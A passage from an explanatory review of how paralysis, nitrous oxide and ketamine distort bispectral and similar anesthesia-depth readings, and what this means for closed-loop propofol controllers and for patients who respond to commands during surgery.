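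The most serious objection is that the volunteers had received no anesthetic. Surgical patients are anesthetized, and paralysis often does not change their index. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* cites experiments in which propofol brought the BIS to between 40 and 50 and a paralyzing drug then left it unchanged. In one of these, with ten volunteers, propofol alone had reduced the forehead muscle signal from 47 to 27 dB, leaving little muscle activity for the paralyzing drug to remove.

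Jin, Baik and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of neuromuscular blockade on phase lag entropy and bispectral index*, randomly assigned patients who had just lost consciousness under propofol to receive either the paralyzing drug rocuronium or salt water. Over four minutes, the average BIS fell from 60 to 48 with rocuronium and from 59 to 47 with salt water. Without the salt-water group, the researchers might have blamed rocuronium for a fall caused by propofol. In an earlier study they describe, the BIS fell from 85 to 58 after a paralyzing drug was given while the anesthetic dose stayed constant. They suggest the results differ because the earlier patients were more lightly sedated and had more muscle activity to lose.

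Paralysis has little effect on the index of a deeply anesthetized patient, but it can lower the index substantially in someone who is awake or nearly so, when an anesthetist most needs a high reading as a warning. This difference reconciles most of the evidence.

The index still contains some information from the brain. In *Changes of BIS and AEPex at the return of consciousness during emergence*, Kang, Scott and colleagues kept 15 patients completely paralyzed after surgery while the propofol wore off, and used the isolated forearm to detect when they regained consciousness. The average BIS rose significantly as the patients woke, but individual patients' values overlapped, so no threshold would have separated every conscious patient from every unconscious one.

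The blog post's author adds that trials of BIS monitoring have reduced awareness with recall even though they allowed paralyzing drugs. This is possible if the index rises in all but a few patients who wake. The author proposes a trial with deep paralysis throughout anesthesia, which would test the monitor in the conditions where it seems weakest.

### What a controller would do

None of these experiments connected the monitor to a drug pump, but the controllers' rules show how they would respond. Suppose a paralyzed patient starts to wake because the propofol dose is too low, and the controller's set point is 50. Without paralysis, returning muscle activity would help push the index toward 95, producing an error of up to 45 points. If the index reaches only 66 or 73, the medians in Schuller's experiment, the error is 16 or 23 points. The controller still gives more drug, but its first response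 is weaker.

At a reading of 55, Liu's dual-loop controller might change only the opioid because the error is small, leaving the propofol dose too low. At a reading of 44, a controller with a target of 50 would reduce the dose even though the patient was awake.

This error is close to zero in a deeply anesthetized patient and grows as the patient wakes, unlike the constant offset in the earlier example of a faulty sensor. The index therefore changes less over the whole range of doses. A paralyzed volunteer whose index is 44 with no anesthetic might also have an index of 44 at a surgical dose of propofol, and the controller cannot distinguish the two from the index alone.

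The signal quality check would not help, because paralysis makes the recording cleaner. AsisTIVA's safeguard against too much muscle activity would not respond either, because paralysis reduces that activity. The system's minimum propofol concentration would keep the pump running, but the dose might be too low for some patients.

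## Patients who answer commands while the index reads as anesthetized

The awake volunteers had taken no anesthetic, so their low readings do not show how often the index misses consciousness during surgery. The isolated forearm technique can help measure this because it leaves one of the patient's hands unparalyzed, allowing the patient to squeeze on command while the monitor is running. The Royal College of Anaesthetists found that British anesthetists used the technique in only 0.03% of general anesthetics, so nearly all the evidence comes from research studies.

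### Surgery at an index of 55 to 60

In *The ability of bispectral index to detect intra-operative wakefulness during isoflurane/air anaesthesia*, Russell (2013) studied 34 women having major gynecological surgery under isoflurane and the paralyzing drug atracurium. Russell adjusted the isoflurane to keep the BIS between 55 and 60, the light end of the recommended range, and played taped commands during the operation. Eleven women responded with the correct hand movement, 32 times in all.

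A companion study, *The ability of bispectral index to detect intra-operative wakefulness during total intravenous anaesthesia* (2013), had the same target but used propofol and remifentanil. In it, 16 of 22 women answered commands, on 80 occasions in total.

| | Isoflurane | Propofol and remifentanil |
|---|---|---|
| Women who responded | 11 of 34 | 16 of 22 |
| Responses the BIS detected | 17 of 32 (53%) | 47 of 80 (59%) |
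| False alarms | 660 | 220 |
| Share of alarms with a response | 3% | 18% |
| Median BIS at a response (range) | 60 (36–83) | 61 (37–80) |
| Median BIS at eye opening after surgery | 77 | 75 |

The count of 660 false alarms overstates the problem. The target was just below 60, so if any reading above 60 counted as an alarm, ordinary fluctuation would have caused many of them. Some of the alarms may also have been correct, because a patient whose hand doesn't move may still be conscious.

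The missed responses are harder to excuse. The published error rates imply about 2,100 checks without a response in the isoflurane study, so women responded at roughly 1.5% of all checks. They responded at 2.5% of checks when the BIS indicated consciousness and about 1% when it did not. The index did somewhat better with propofol, where patients responded at 5% of checks overall, 18% when it indicated consciousness, and about 2.6% when it did not. Those differences are real, but an anesthetist who saw a reassuring number could not rule out that the patient would answer.

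Setting a separate threshold for each patient would not have helped much either, because the index differed from one response to the next in women who responded more than once.

In the propofol study, the index was 14 points lower when women responded during surgery than when they opened their eyes afterwards. The estimated concentration of propofol in the brain was about the same both times (2.0 and 2.1 µg/ml), so propofol alone can't explain the gap. Muscle activity might, because atracurium was suppressing it during the operation and had presumably worn off or been reversed by the time the women opened their eyes. Remifentanil and the different levels of stimulation could also have contributed.

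A quarter of the responses under propofol came at a BIS of 52 or lower, where a closed-loop controller with a set point of 50 would have added little drug or reduced the dose. The concentration limits in Liu's dual-loop controller would seldom have applied, because the women responded at propofol concentrations of 1.2 to 4.0 µg/ml, almost entirely within the range it allows.

None of the 56 women remembered the surgery. Two in the propofol study vaguely remembered squeezing fingers, and one in the isoflurane study remembered a pleasant dream. Postoperative interviews like those in the controller trials would therefore have recorded no awareness of surgery, even though nearly half the women had responded during it. Russell concluded that a target of 55 to 60 may leave an unacceptable number of patients conscious. The studies do not show how many would respond at a target of 50.

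### Commands after intubation

The better evidence for ordinary practice comes from two international studies that tested patients just after the breathing tube went in. Robert Sanders and colleagues ran the first, *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), at six sites. Of 260 adults, 12 (4.6%) responded to commands, and five of those squeezed a second time to report pain. None of the 253 patients interviewed after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

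The average index was higher in the responders, but with a wide spread in both groups:

| | Responders | Non-responders |
|---|---|---|
| Before intubation | 54 ± 20 | 42 ± 14 |
| After intubation | 52 ± 16 | 43 ± 16 |

The figures after the ± are standard deviations. If the readings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen responder would have a higher index than a randomly chosen non-responder about 69% of the time before intubation and 66% after it. In the volunteers used to calibrate the BIS, the corresponding figure for propofol was 97.6%. The estimate is rough because there were only 12 responders, but the monitor clearly separated these patients much less well than it did the volunteers. The responders' average of 52 is very close to the usual target of controllers.

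Half of the responders showed signs of a stress response, which includes changes such as a racing pulse, compared with 2.4% of the others.

Younger patients had responded more often, so the second study enrolled only people aged 18 to 40. Richard Lennertz, Sanders and their colleagues published it online in 2022. Of 338 patients at ten hospitals, 37 (11%) responded, including 13% of the women and 6% of the men. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), about half of the responders signaled pain. Nobody remembered the commands, although one participant clearly recalled the surgery. An editorial in the journal that published the study, *Presumption of insensibility during general anaesthesia* (2023), points out that the anesthetics followed usual clinical practice, so deliberately light dosing cannot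 explain the result.

Lennertz's group also included nonsense statements to check whether patients were really answering. Thirteen patients moved after a command but not after nonsense, and four did the reverse. The difference is barely statistically significant (P = 0.049). It supports the view that patients were responding to meaning, but the four who moved only after nonsense suggest that some hand movements were not answers, so the true response rate may be a little under 11%.

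Both studies suggest that some patients respond because of a gap in dosing during induction. If the anesthetist gives one injection of hypnotic and then waits for the paralyzing drug to work, the concentration in the brain may already be falling when the breathing tube, a strong stimulus, goes in. In the 2022 study, patients who received anesthetic continuously through this period had less than half the odds of responding. In the 2017 study, breathing an anesthetic vapor before intubation cut the odds by about 80% among patients who were not having entirely intravenous anesthesia.

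The rates of 5% and 11% are far below those in Russell's studies, but they aren't directly comparable. Sanders and Lennertz tested each patient during one short period, while Russell repeated the commands throughout an operation at a deliberately light target. Sanders's group called its estimate conservative.

### Whether guidance by the index makes responses more common

Linassi and colleagues found something more awkward for the monitors when they pooled 22 forearm studies with 1,131 patients. They looked separately at maintenance, which they counted from ten minutes after induction. In studies where anesthetists used a brain monitor to guide the dose, an estimated 57% of patients responded during maintenance. In studies without guidance, 19% did. Memory went the same way, with 15 of 124 guided patients recalling something and 12 of 261 unguided ones. Sanders and colleagues put the causal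 question in the title of their accompanying editorial, *Can use of frontal EEG monitoring increase intraoperative connected consciousness?*

Dosing by the index could, in principle, leave patients able to respond if paralysis lowers the reading and anesthetists cut the dose too far in response. But the 57% comes from only four guided studies, and their targets matter. Kerssens and colleagues (2003) aimed for a BIS of 60 to 70, which they called deep sedation. Russell (2006) used the Narcotrend monitor and aimed for stage C0, well short of the deepest stages on its A-to-F scale. The other two are Russell's 2013 studies.

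| Guided study | Target | Responded during maintenance | Remembered something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerssens, intravenous | BIS 60–70 | 27 of 56 | 9 |
| Russell 2006, intravenous | Narcotrend C0 | 12 of 12 | 4 |
| Russell 2013, isoflurane | BIS 55–60 | 11 of 34 | 0 |
| Russell 2013, propofol | BIS 55–60 | 16 of 22 | 2 |

None of these anesthetists aimed for a BIS of 50. Nine of the 15 patients with memories were in the study whose BIS target was above the range recommended for surgery. The two patients from 2013 remembered squeezing fingers, which Linassi and colleagues counted as recall.

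Other studies used deeper targets but tested patients only around induction, so they can't be included in the maintenance comparison. At a BIS target of 50 to 60, 8 of 20 patients responded. At 40 to 60, 7 of 51 responded in one study and 12 of 260 in the 2017 cohort, where only some patients had a monitor. Patients seem to have responded less often at deeper targets, although the drugs and patients also differed.

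Light anesthetic targets seem the most likely explanation for the high response rate, but the pooled data do not establish it. Two anesthesiologists who did not know the forearm results rated every regimen by its drugs and doses, and among the four guided studies they classified only Kerssens's as light. Across all the studies, light regimens did not produce significantly more responses. Yet Linassi and colleagues themselves place the doses in Russell's 2013 studies in the lower range of clinical practice. Isoflurane was at about 0.3 MAC (1 MAC is the concentration that keeps half of patients still when the surgeon cuts).

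The choice of drug explains less than one might expect. Most guided patients had intravenous anesthesia, and patients on intravenous drugs responded more often in general. The totals can be split by drug from the individual study results, leaving out 50 unguided patients for whom the review gives no maintenance figure:

| Responded during maintenance | Guided | Unguided |
|---|---|---|
| Intravenous | 55 of 90 (61%) | 32 of 102 (31%) |
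| Inhaled | 11 of 34 (32%) | 110 of 390 (28%) |

If the unguided patients had received the same mix of drugs as the guided ones, their overall response rate would rise only from 29% to about 30%, still far below the guided group's 53%. (These are simple proportions, so they differ from the pooled estimates of 57% and 19%.) Almost all of the gap is in intravenous anesthesia, where Linassi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. The unguided intravenous group is also an odd mix of three regimens. Of its 32 responders, 23 received midazolam with alfentanil, a combination that its own investigator described as "general amnesia" rather than general anesthesia.

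Age does not explain the result either. Response rates during maintenance fell with age, and the guided patients averaged 67 years while the unguided ones averaged 34, so if anything the guided group should have responded less.

The kind of surgery may matter more. Eleven of the 17 unguided regimens were for caesarean sections, in which many women responded early and then stopped. In one of those studies, 29 of 30 women responded, none of them during maintenance. The estimated share of patients who responded at any time is 64% with guidance and 48% without, which is not a significant difference. Results in the unguided studies range from 0 of 68 patients responding to 47 of 50, so a few more studies on either side could change the comparison substantially.

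Only seven of the 22 studies were randomized trials, and all seven tested unguided regimens. No study in this literature had randomly assigned patients to guided or unguided anesthesia and then asked them to squeeze a hand. Such a trial would be manageable, since detecting a rise in the response rate from 5% to 10% would take about 430 patients per group, far fewer than a trial of remembered awareness would need. Until someone runs it, it is reasonable to suspect that guidance to light targets causes connected consciousness, but the same claim about a target of 50 is little more than a guess.

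### Readings from repeated awakenings

Forearm studies can detect only connected consciousness. Wehrman, Schuller and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship of bispectral index values to conscious state*, also studied disconnected consciousness and unconsciousness. They gave 70 volunteers propofol or the sedative dexmedetomidine, woke them repeatedly and asked what they had just been experiencing. This produced 1,381 EEG recordings, each paired with a report. They then calculated the BIS with openibis, the short program Connor wrote to imitate the monitor.

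| State | Mean BIS | Standard deviation | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, before the drug | 95.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Connected, with the drug | 84.0 | 10.9 | 15.1 |
| Disconnected | 70.0 | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Unconscious | 68.1 | 16.1 | 26.8 |

The index tracked the blood concentration of both drugs. It distinguished connected volunteers from the rest with 86% accuracy, and disconnected volunteers from unconscious ones with 74% accuracy.

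The second figure, 74%, is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two means are only 1.9 points apart and the readings in each state vary far more than that. If the readings followed bell-shaped distributions and each state had the same number of recordings, the best single cutoff would be right only about 52% of the time. The 74% probably largely reflects one state being more common than the other, or the use of information beyond a single cutoff. The same calculation gives about 72% for identifying connected volunteers, instead of 86%.

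In surgery, errors about whether a patient is connected matter more than errors about whether they are dreaming. Relying on the index can lead to errors about connectedness in both directions. Unconscious volunteers had an average index of 68, so a controller with a set point of 50 would have given more drug to many people who were already unconscious. Part of the spread may come from openibis, because its individual values vary around those of the real monitor.

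The index averaged 84 in connected volunteers and 52 in the patients who responded after intubation in the 2017 study, although both groups could follow an instruction. The volunteers were unparalyzed and had no surgery, while the patients had a tube in the windpipe and had been given a paralyzing drug, commonly with an opioid. Paralysis could plausibly explain much of the gap, since it sharply lowered the index in Schuller's awake volunteers.

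### What a hand squeeze shows

So far, a squeeze has counted as evidence of connected consciousness. Sanders and the anesthesiologist Jamie Sleigh defend that reading. In 2012, they and two colleagues argued that an unresponsive person may still be conscious. Outside an operating room, few people would doubt that someone who squeezed a hand on request was conscious.

Jaideep Pandit, an anesthetist in Oxford, doubts that patients who answer commands under anesthesia are fully conscious. Pandit (2013), in *Isolated forearm*, proposed the term "dysanaesthesia" for a partial state in which patients can follow a command but seem untroubled by the operation. A fully conscious person who felt the surgery and had one working hand would surely try to get someone's attention. Most patients in forearm studies lie still until somebody speaks to them, and afterwards they either don't remember it or aren't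 distressed by what they remember. On this view, the anesthetic is still having much of its intended effect.

Pandit's other argument concerns patients who receive no paralyzing drug. They can move any limb, so researchers can test them without a cuff. Pandit (2015), in *An observational study of the 'isolated forearm technique' in unparalysed, spontaneously breathing patients*, gave commands every two minutes to 100 people having urological surgery. Twenty-four moved during the operation, but none moved to command. A second series with BIS monitoring, *Absence of Movement to Command With a Pseudo-"Isolated Forearm Technique"* (2025), brought the total to 300 patients, none of whom responded to command. The response rate is therefore probably below about 1%, compared with 5% and 11% in paralyzed patients after intubation.

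Since then, doctors at a hospital in Hitachi, Japan, have described one possible exception among 100 unparalyzed patients given the sedative remimazolam. A woman with a BIS of 50 squeezed when asked to. When told to squeeze twice if it hurt, she squeezed only once, which is hard to interpret. One response in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.5%, so this study alone cannot rule out the rate Sanders found.

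If the difference is real, it needs explaining. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, offers a theory based on *efference copies*, which are copies of movement commands that go to the brain's cortex. The brain compares the intended movement with feedback from the body:

- In a lightly anesthetized patient who can move, the two match and the cortex stays quiet.
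- In a fully paralyzed patient nothing moves, and the mismatch arouses the cortex, sometimes to the point of terrified wakefulness.
- With one hand free, most of the body is still paralyzed, so the patient becomes aroused enough to understand a command. Squeezing the hand then restores the match and prevents further arousal.

In support, Pandit cites the British national audit, which found about one report of awareness per 8,000 anesthetics with a paralyzing drug and one per 136,000 without.

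A simpler explanation fits much of this evidence. Unparalyzed patients move when their anesthesia becomes too light, and the anesthetist gives more drug. This happened to 24 of Pandit's first 100 patients, perhaps before they were awake enough to follow an instruction. A paralyzing drug prevents this warning movement, whether or not it arouses the brain. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, Pandit's patients breathed through a device that sits above the voice box, which is probably less stimulating than a tube through it.

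Pandit replies that doses in the two kinds of study were similar, and that even at the end of the operation, when patients moved to expel the airway device, they did not respond to commands until after waking. That last observation is hard to interpret, because responding to a command is one of the usual signs that a patient has woken.

Pandit acknowledges weaknesses in the theory. It came after the observations it explains, so critics could call it a theory of convenience. Patients in forearm studies also know beforehand that someone will ask them to move, which might account for their calm. And he thinks they would occasionally move unprompted if the commands were less frequent. This last point weakens the original case for dysanaesthesia, because the lack of spontaneous movement may result from how researchers run the test. The 2025 paper leaves open whether any of these movements signify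 consciousness.

One could test whether paralysis arouses the brain by giving patients the same light dose of anesthetic, randomly assigning them to paralysis with a cuff or to no paralysis, and reading both groups the same commands. If it does, the index has an extra problem, because the paralyzing drug lowers the index while bringing the patient closer to waking.

The reports of pain are the best evidence that responders are not free of distress. In one cohort, 5 of 12 responders signaled pain, and in the other, about half of 37 did. But the usual instruction is to squeeze twice if in pain, and a drowsy patient might obey "squeeze twice" and miss the "if". Asking some patients to squeeze twice if they are comfortable would show how often this happens.

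The subtitle of Pryor and Veselis's (2017) editorial on the first cohort, *Isolated Forearm Test: Replicated, Relevant, and Unexplained*, still seems a fair description. It seems more likely than not that most of these patients were conscious in some form, because an unconscious brain seems unlikely to understand speech. It is far less certain how much they felt or how much it bothered them.

Berger-Estilita, Absalom and Gelb (2026), who support EEG monitoring, accept in *Making brain monitoring routine* that the indices predict responses to command poorly. They object that many forearm studies used intentionally low doses, that a response without recall may not correspond to any harm patients care about, and that nobody should use the index as a yes-or-no detector of awareness. The objection about low doses applies to Russell's studies but hardly to the two intubation cohorts. They also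 want anesthetists to read the EEG waveform along with the index, but a controller that receives only the index cannot do this.

Even if these patients were in a state of dysanaesthesia, the index reading would still be wrong. Pandit argues that patients respond to commands only when the concentration of anesthetic is unacceptably low, whatever the BIS reading, and that anesthetists should respond by giving more.

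## Drugs the index ignores or reads backwards

The bispectral index was developed mostly from EEGs of people given propofol, midazolam, isoflurane or thiopental. All four strengthen the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, and slow the EEG as the dose rises. Surgical patients often receive other drugs too, such as nitrous oxide, ketamine and dexmedetomidine. These act through different mechanisms and change the EEG in different ways, so the same index value can mean different things depending on which drugs the patient has received.

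### Unregistered and reversed effects

The index of the invented patient from the controller section settles at 95 − 10c, where c is the propofol concentration in µg/ml. Suppose this patient also receives a second drug that contributes as much to unconsciousness as 1 µg/ml of propofol. The controller still holds the index at 50, so how much propofol it gives depends only on how the second drug changes the index.

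| Second drug's effect on the index | Propofol under the controller | Combined effect, as propofol |
|---|---|---|
| No second drug | 4.5 µg/ml | 4.5 µg/ml |
| Falls 10 points (fully registered) | 3.5 µg/ml | 4.5 µg/ml |
| No change (unregistered) | 4.5 µg/ml | 5.5 µg/ml |
| Rises 15 points (reversed) | 6.0 µg/ml | 7.0 µg/ml |
| Falls 20 points (exaggerated) | 2.5 µg/ml | 3.5 µg/ml |

If a drug deepens anesthesia but the index stays the same, the effect is *unregistered*, and the controller fails to reduce the propofol. If the index rises instead, the effect is *reversed*, and the controller adds propofol when the patient needs less. Both errors lead to overdose. An *exaggerated* effect leads to underdose, because the index falls further than the patient's state justifies.

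### Nitrous oxide under a closed loop

Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, is too weak to anesthetize a patient by itself, so anesthetists combine it with other drugs. It dulls pain and is somewhat hypnotic, so patients who breathe it should need less propofol. In earlier studies it cut the induction dose of propofol by 44%, the concentration needed to prevent a response to surgery by 30%, and consumption during maintenance by 15% to 25%. But in most of those studies the anesthetists knew who was breathing the gas and adjusted the propofol by hand according to blood pressure and other clinical signs.

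Liu and colleagues used their dual-loop controller to remove that bias. In their double-blind trial, 302 patients breathed 60% nitrous oxide and 299 did not, and the controller held everyone to a BIS of 50. The researchers decided in advance that a 20% reduction in either drug would matter clinically. The nitrous oxide group used 6% less propofol, and remifentanil use did not differ significantly between the groups.

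| | Nitrous oxide | No nitrous oxide |
|---|---|---|
| Time with BIS from 40 to 60 | 79% | 76% |
| Propofol, all patients (mg/kg per hour) | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Propofol, men | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Propofol, women | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Men who moved | 4% | 14% |
| Women who moved | 8% | 13% |
| Patients treated for high blood pressure | 7% | 15% |
| Patients given a paralyzing drug during maintenance | 43% | 49% |
| Patients whose propofol minimum was lowered | 51% | 34% |

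One reading is that nitrous oxide really does spare little propofol. Earlier estimates of the savings could be too high because the gas blunts the rise in blood pressure during surgery, as the treatment figures suggest. An anesthetist who doses by blood pressure would then give less propofol even if the patient were no more deeply unconscious. Liu's patients were also receiving remifentanil, which left less pain for the gas to relieve. Lidocaine, a local anesthetic sometimes given intravenously, behaves similarly. Chatzistavridis, Gkiouliava and colleagues (2026), in *Propofol Target-Controlled Infusion with the Eleveld Model*, describe a BIS-guided study in which lidocaine reduced the need for propofol only during surgical stimulation.

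The other reading is that the index does not register nitrous oxide, so the controller gave nearly a full dose of propofol on top of it. Several earlier studies support this, finding that the gas left the BIS unchanged in volunteers and patients without painful stimulation, and that the BIS tracked clinical ratings of sedation poorly. Liu and colleagues accept that a controller using another measure might have saved more propofol. They suggest that nitrous oxide activates the sympathetic nervous system, which excites the EEG after painful stimuli, so the BIS falls less than the gas's potency would predict. If the true saving were 20%, the patients who breathed the gas would have needed about 3.8 mg/kg of propofol per hour, but they received 4.5, or 17% too much.

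The gas had an effect that the propofol dose did not reflect. Men who breathed it moved much less often, on almost the same amount of propofol. Extra paralysis cannot explain this, because fewer of them received a paralyzing drug. Liu's group attributes the difference to an action on the spinal cord, which plays a large part in movement in response to surgery. If that is right, the difference in movement doesn't establish whether the men were more deeply unconscious.

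Nitrous oxide seems to have had some effect on the index. Investigators lowered the propofol minimum when the index stayed too low, and they did so more often in patients breathing nitrous oxide, which is hard to explain if the gas had no effect on the index. Until someone lowered the minimum, the controller couldn't cut propofol below it, so the 6% may slightly understate even the reduction that came from the gas's effect on the index.

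Liu's group also reports that the gas reduced propofol use more in women than in men. The published analysis gives results for the gas and for sex but no separate result for their interaction, so this difference may be due to chance.

The index probably registers only part of nitrous oxide's effect during surgery. The trial can't show how much, because it used the index both to set the dose and to define equal depth. An automatic controller treats the two groups alike, but the comparison is fair only if a BIS of 50 corresponds to the same depth of anesthesia with and without nitrous oxide. Researchers could check this by finding the propofol concentration at which patients stop answering commands, with and without the gas, and recording the index at that point.

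### Ketamine with the monitor hidden

Ketamine is an anesthetic that blocks NMDA receptors, through which nerve cells excite one another. Anesthetists often add a low dose to propofol to reduce pain after surgery. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (Chauhan and Khan, 2026) describes an influential model in which low concentrations of the drug mainly quiet inhibitory nerve cells, so the cells they normally restrain become more active and fast EEG activity increases. Depth monitors treat fast activity as a sign of wakefulness.

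Researchers in British Columbia tested what this does to the wavelet index, which the NeuroSENSE monitor displays. They randomly assigned 30 adults having knee ligament surgery to one of three groups:

- **Full dose:** 0.5 mg/kg of ketamine before the propofol, then 10 µg/kg per minute.
- **Half dose:** 0.25 mg/kg, then 5 µg/kg per minute.
- **Control:** no ketamine.

The anesthetists set the propofol and remifentanil by hand, with the monitor's screen covered.

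Seven minutes after the propofol started, the index was 17 points higher in the full-dose group than in the control group. It was still about 15 points higher at the start of surgery and during the operation. Before surgery began, it went above 60 in seven of the nine full-dose patients in the analysis and above 70 in three. None of them showed clinical signs of light anesthesia, and their heart rate and blood pressure did not respond to stimulation. The full-dose patients received no paralyzing drug, so they could have moved.

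The comparison is harder to interpret during surgery because the control patients tended to receive more propofol, which would have lowered their index and widened the gap. The anesthetists also knew how much ketamine each patient was getting and may have adjusted the other drugs accordingly. The researchers could not tell whether ketamine had raised the index or the index had failed to show the extra depth.

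The change in the index in the minutes after induction suggests a reversed effect at the full dose. The index fell as the propofol took effect, then rose gradually, a rise not seen in the control group. Surgical stimulation usually causes a faster rise. The evidence is less clear at half dose, because some patients showed signs of light anesthesia while the index was high, so the reading may have been right for them.

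A second monitor would not have exposed the problem. Schüler, Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of ketamine on depth of hypnosis indices*, replayed EEG recordings from 27 patients under the same three dosing schemes into a NeuroSENSE, a BIS and an Entropy monitor. Ten minutes after induction, all three gave higher values with ketamine, and ketamine did not change how well they agreed with one another. The monitors use different formulas, but they all respond to the fast activity that ketamine adds.

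### The same score with more propofol

Napoleone, van Heusden and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Low-Dose Intraoperative Ketamine on Closed-Loop-Controlled General Anesthesia*, then used the NeuroSENSE index to control the pumps. To test whether ketamine would disturb the controller, they randomly assigned 60 patients to receive either ketamine on the half-dose scheme, for up to 45 minutes, or saline. By the usual measure, ketamine did not disturb control. The index was within 10 points of the set point for 86.6% of the maintenance phase with ketamine and 86.4% without it, a difference well inside the range the researchers had defined as equivalent.

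However, the controller gave the ketamine patients *more* propofol, even though ketamine is itself an anesthetic. The difference was 24.9 µg/kg per minute (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 43.1), about a sixth of the rate at which the anesthetists in the hidden-monitor trial started their propofol infusions.

Napoleone and colleagues infer that this dose of ketamine did not change the controller's performance, and they call for further study of the higher propofol dose. Both are reasonable, but performance here means keeping the index near its target, which a controller can do even if the index is misleading.

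### Ketamine while propofol stays constant

In a controlled loop, the pump's adjustments mask much of a drug's effect on the index. In *Effect of Ketamine on the Bispectral Index, Spectral Edge Frequency*, Linassi, Troyas and colleagues (2024) avoided this by holding the estimated concentrations of propofol and remifentanil steady. They studied 14 women who had breast surgery without a paralyzing drug. Each received about 0.57 mg/kg of ketamine roughly 15 minutes into the operation.

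The median BIS before ketamine was 35.6, already below the recommended range. It passed 60 about 4 minutes after the injection, peaked at a median of 71.5 around 12 minutes later and fell below 60 again about 45 minutes after the injection. The patients' estimated propofol concentration stayed the same throughout. A reading of 71.5 would normally suggest that a patient was awake or close to waking.

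The peak came well after the estimated ketamine concentration had begun to fall. Linassi and colleagues fitted a curve to the average BIS as a function of that concentration, k, in µg/ml:

BIS = 47.8 + 52.1(1 − k) − 47.0(1 − k)²

The curve starts at 48 at the highest concentration, where k is 1, and peaks at about 62 when k has fallen to 0.45. This peak is lower than 71.5 because the women reached their individual maximums at different times, and those maximums also include momentary noise.

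They attribute the delay to two opposing actions of ketamine. At high concentrations, it also blocks excitatory pathways and produces slow waves, which partly offset the fast activity. As the drug wears off, the fast activity dominates for a while. In an editorial on the study, *The Old Drug Ketamine Keeps on Surprising Us*, Bonhomme (2025) adds another possible explanation. Nobody measured ketamine in the patients' blood, and the modeled timing of its concentration in the brain may be wrong.

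The study had no placebo group, so surgery itself could have raised the index in some patients. A separate monitor of the body's response to painful stimulation showed no significant change. This makes surgery less likely to be the main cause, but 14 patients are too few to exclude a modest response. The researchers also excluded 20 women because the ketamine did not wear off while the other two drugs were stable. This would have excluded anyone who needed more propofol in that period, so the results describe women whose anesthetists saw no need to change the dose.

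Dose also matters. Chatzistavridis and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 0.2 mg/kg of ketamine did not change the BIS. At that dose, the BIS would fail to register any deepening of anesthesia, rather than move in the wrong direction. Chauhan and Khan caution that injections and slow infusions can affect the EEG differently even when the average exposure is the same, so these studies don't support a single correction.

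### What a 15-point rise does to the dose

If ketamine raises the index by 15 points, the controller gives the invented patient a third more propofol (6.0 µg/ml instead of 4.5), just as it would with a 15-point sensor error. If the ketamine also has the same effect as 1 µg/ml of propofol, the combined effect is over 50% more than intended.

Liu's dual-loop controller would not go that far, because its default settings cap propofol at 5 µg/ml. It would still respond quickly at first, because it corrects more strongly when the index is above 60. In a 70 kg patient receiving 4.8 mg/kg of propofol per hour, raising the infusion by a third for the 40 minutes that Linassi's patients spent above 60 would add about 75 mg. Linassi and colleagues warn that anesthetists who react to the reading in this way could push patients into burst suppression, which earlier studies have linked to delirium after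 surgery.

An apparent solution is to raise the set point when the patient receives ketamine. Tundra Space's *Feasibility of Closed-loop TCI Based on New BIS Baseline* lists a trial along these lines, meant to measure how esketamine, one of ketamine's two mirror-image forms, shifts the EEG and to derive a new baseline for the controller. This could work during a steady infusion if the shift is similar across patients.

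Raising the set point would be riskier after a single injection of ketamine, because the shift in the index is temporary. Suppose the set point moves from 50 to 65 to cancel a 15-point rise and prevent an overdose of propofol. While the rise lasts, the hypothetical patient gets the usual 4.5 µg/ml. Once the ketamine wears off, the controller still holds the index at 65 by reducing the propofol to 3.0 µg/ml, a third too little, which could leave the patient close to waking.

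### Whether ketamine deepens anesthesia as the index rises

The values above show that ketamine can raise the index, but the claim that the patient is more deeply anesthetized at the same time is partly an inference. Chatzistavridis and colleagues point out that neither the 0.2 mg/kg study nor Linassi's had a measure of depth independent of the EEG, so neither can show what happened to the patients' state.

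Behavioral evidence has to come from elsewhere. In a 1995 study of women going under anesthesia, which Chatzistavridis and colleagues summarize, ketamine and propofol were additive. This has an exact meaning. If a dose P of propofol or a dose K of ketamine is enough to produce unconsciousness alone, then a mixture of p and k is just enough when

p/P + k/K = 1

Chauhan and Khan put the dose of ketamine that induces anesthesia at about 1 to 2 mg/kg, so a patient who has had 0.25 mg/kg should need roughly an eighth to a quarter less propofol to lose consciousness. In a randomized, double-blind trial, *Effect of pretreatment with low-dose Esketamine on the Propofol requirements*, An, Lin and colleagues found that patients first given 0.3 or 0.5 mg/kg of esketamine lost their eyelash reflex, a common sign of unconsciousness, after less propofol than patients given none.

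These findings make the extra propofol in Napoleone's trial look like an error, since the dose would be expected to fall. But they concern induction, and the index peaks later. Bonhomme explains that ketamine also promotes the release of dopamine, acetylcholine and other substances that arouse the cortex, and that the balance between excitation and inhibition depends on the dose and on the other drugs. A fading dose of ketamine may lighten anesthesia somewhat, in which case part of the rise in the index would be accurate. Researchers could help settle the question by reading commands to unparalyzed patients during those 40 minutes, at a propofol dose light enough that some would normally respond.

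A high index under ketamine might be right in one sense, because the patient may well be having experiences. When people take ketamine alone and stop responding, the complexity of their brain activity stays close to its waking level, and many later report dreams or hallucinations. But this would be disconnected consciousness, or experience without awareness of the surroundings, and the fast EEG activity doesn't distinguish a patient who is dreaming from one who can feel the surgery.

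On balance, the evidence for a reversed effect is good at around 0.5 mg/kg and suggestive at 0.25 mg/kg. Better evidence about automatic control has been slow to arrive. Liu's hospital began a placebo-controlled trial of ketamine under its BIS controller, but ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Ketamine and Closed-Loop Anesthesia System (LoopKeta)* lists it as terminated after 67 patients and gives no results. The trial was meant to measure how much ketamine reduces propofol use, so, like the nitrous oxide trial, it would have used the index to judge a drug that may change what the index means. Decentrialz lists a newer trial, still recruiting, that compares ketamine with placebo under the BIS-guided CLADS controller.

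### Dexmedetomidine and low readings in rousable patients

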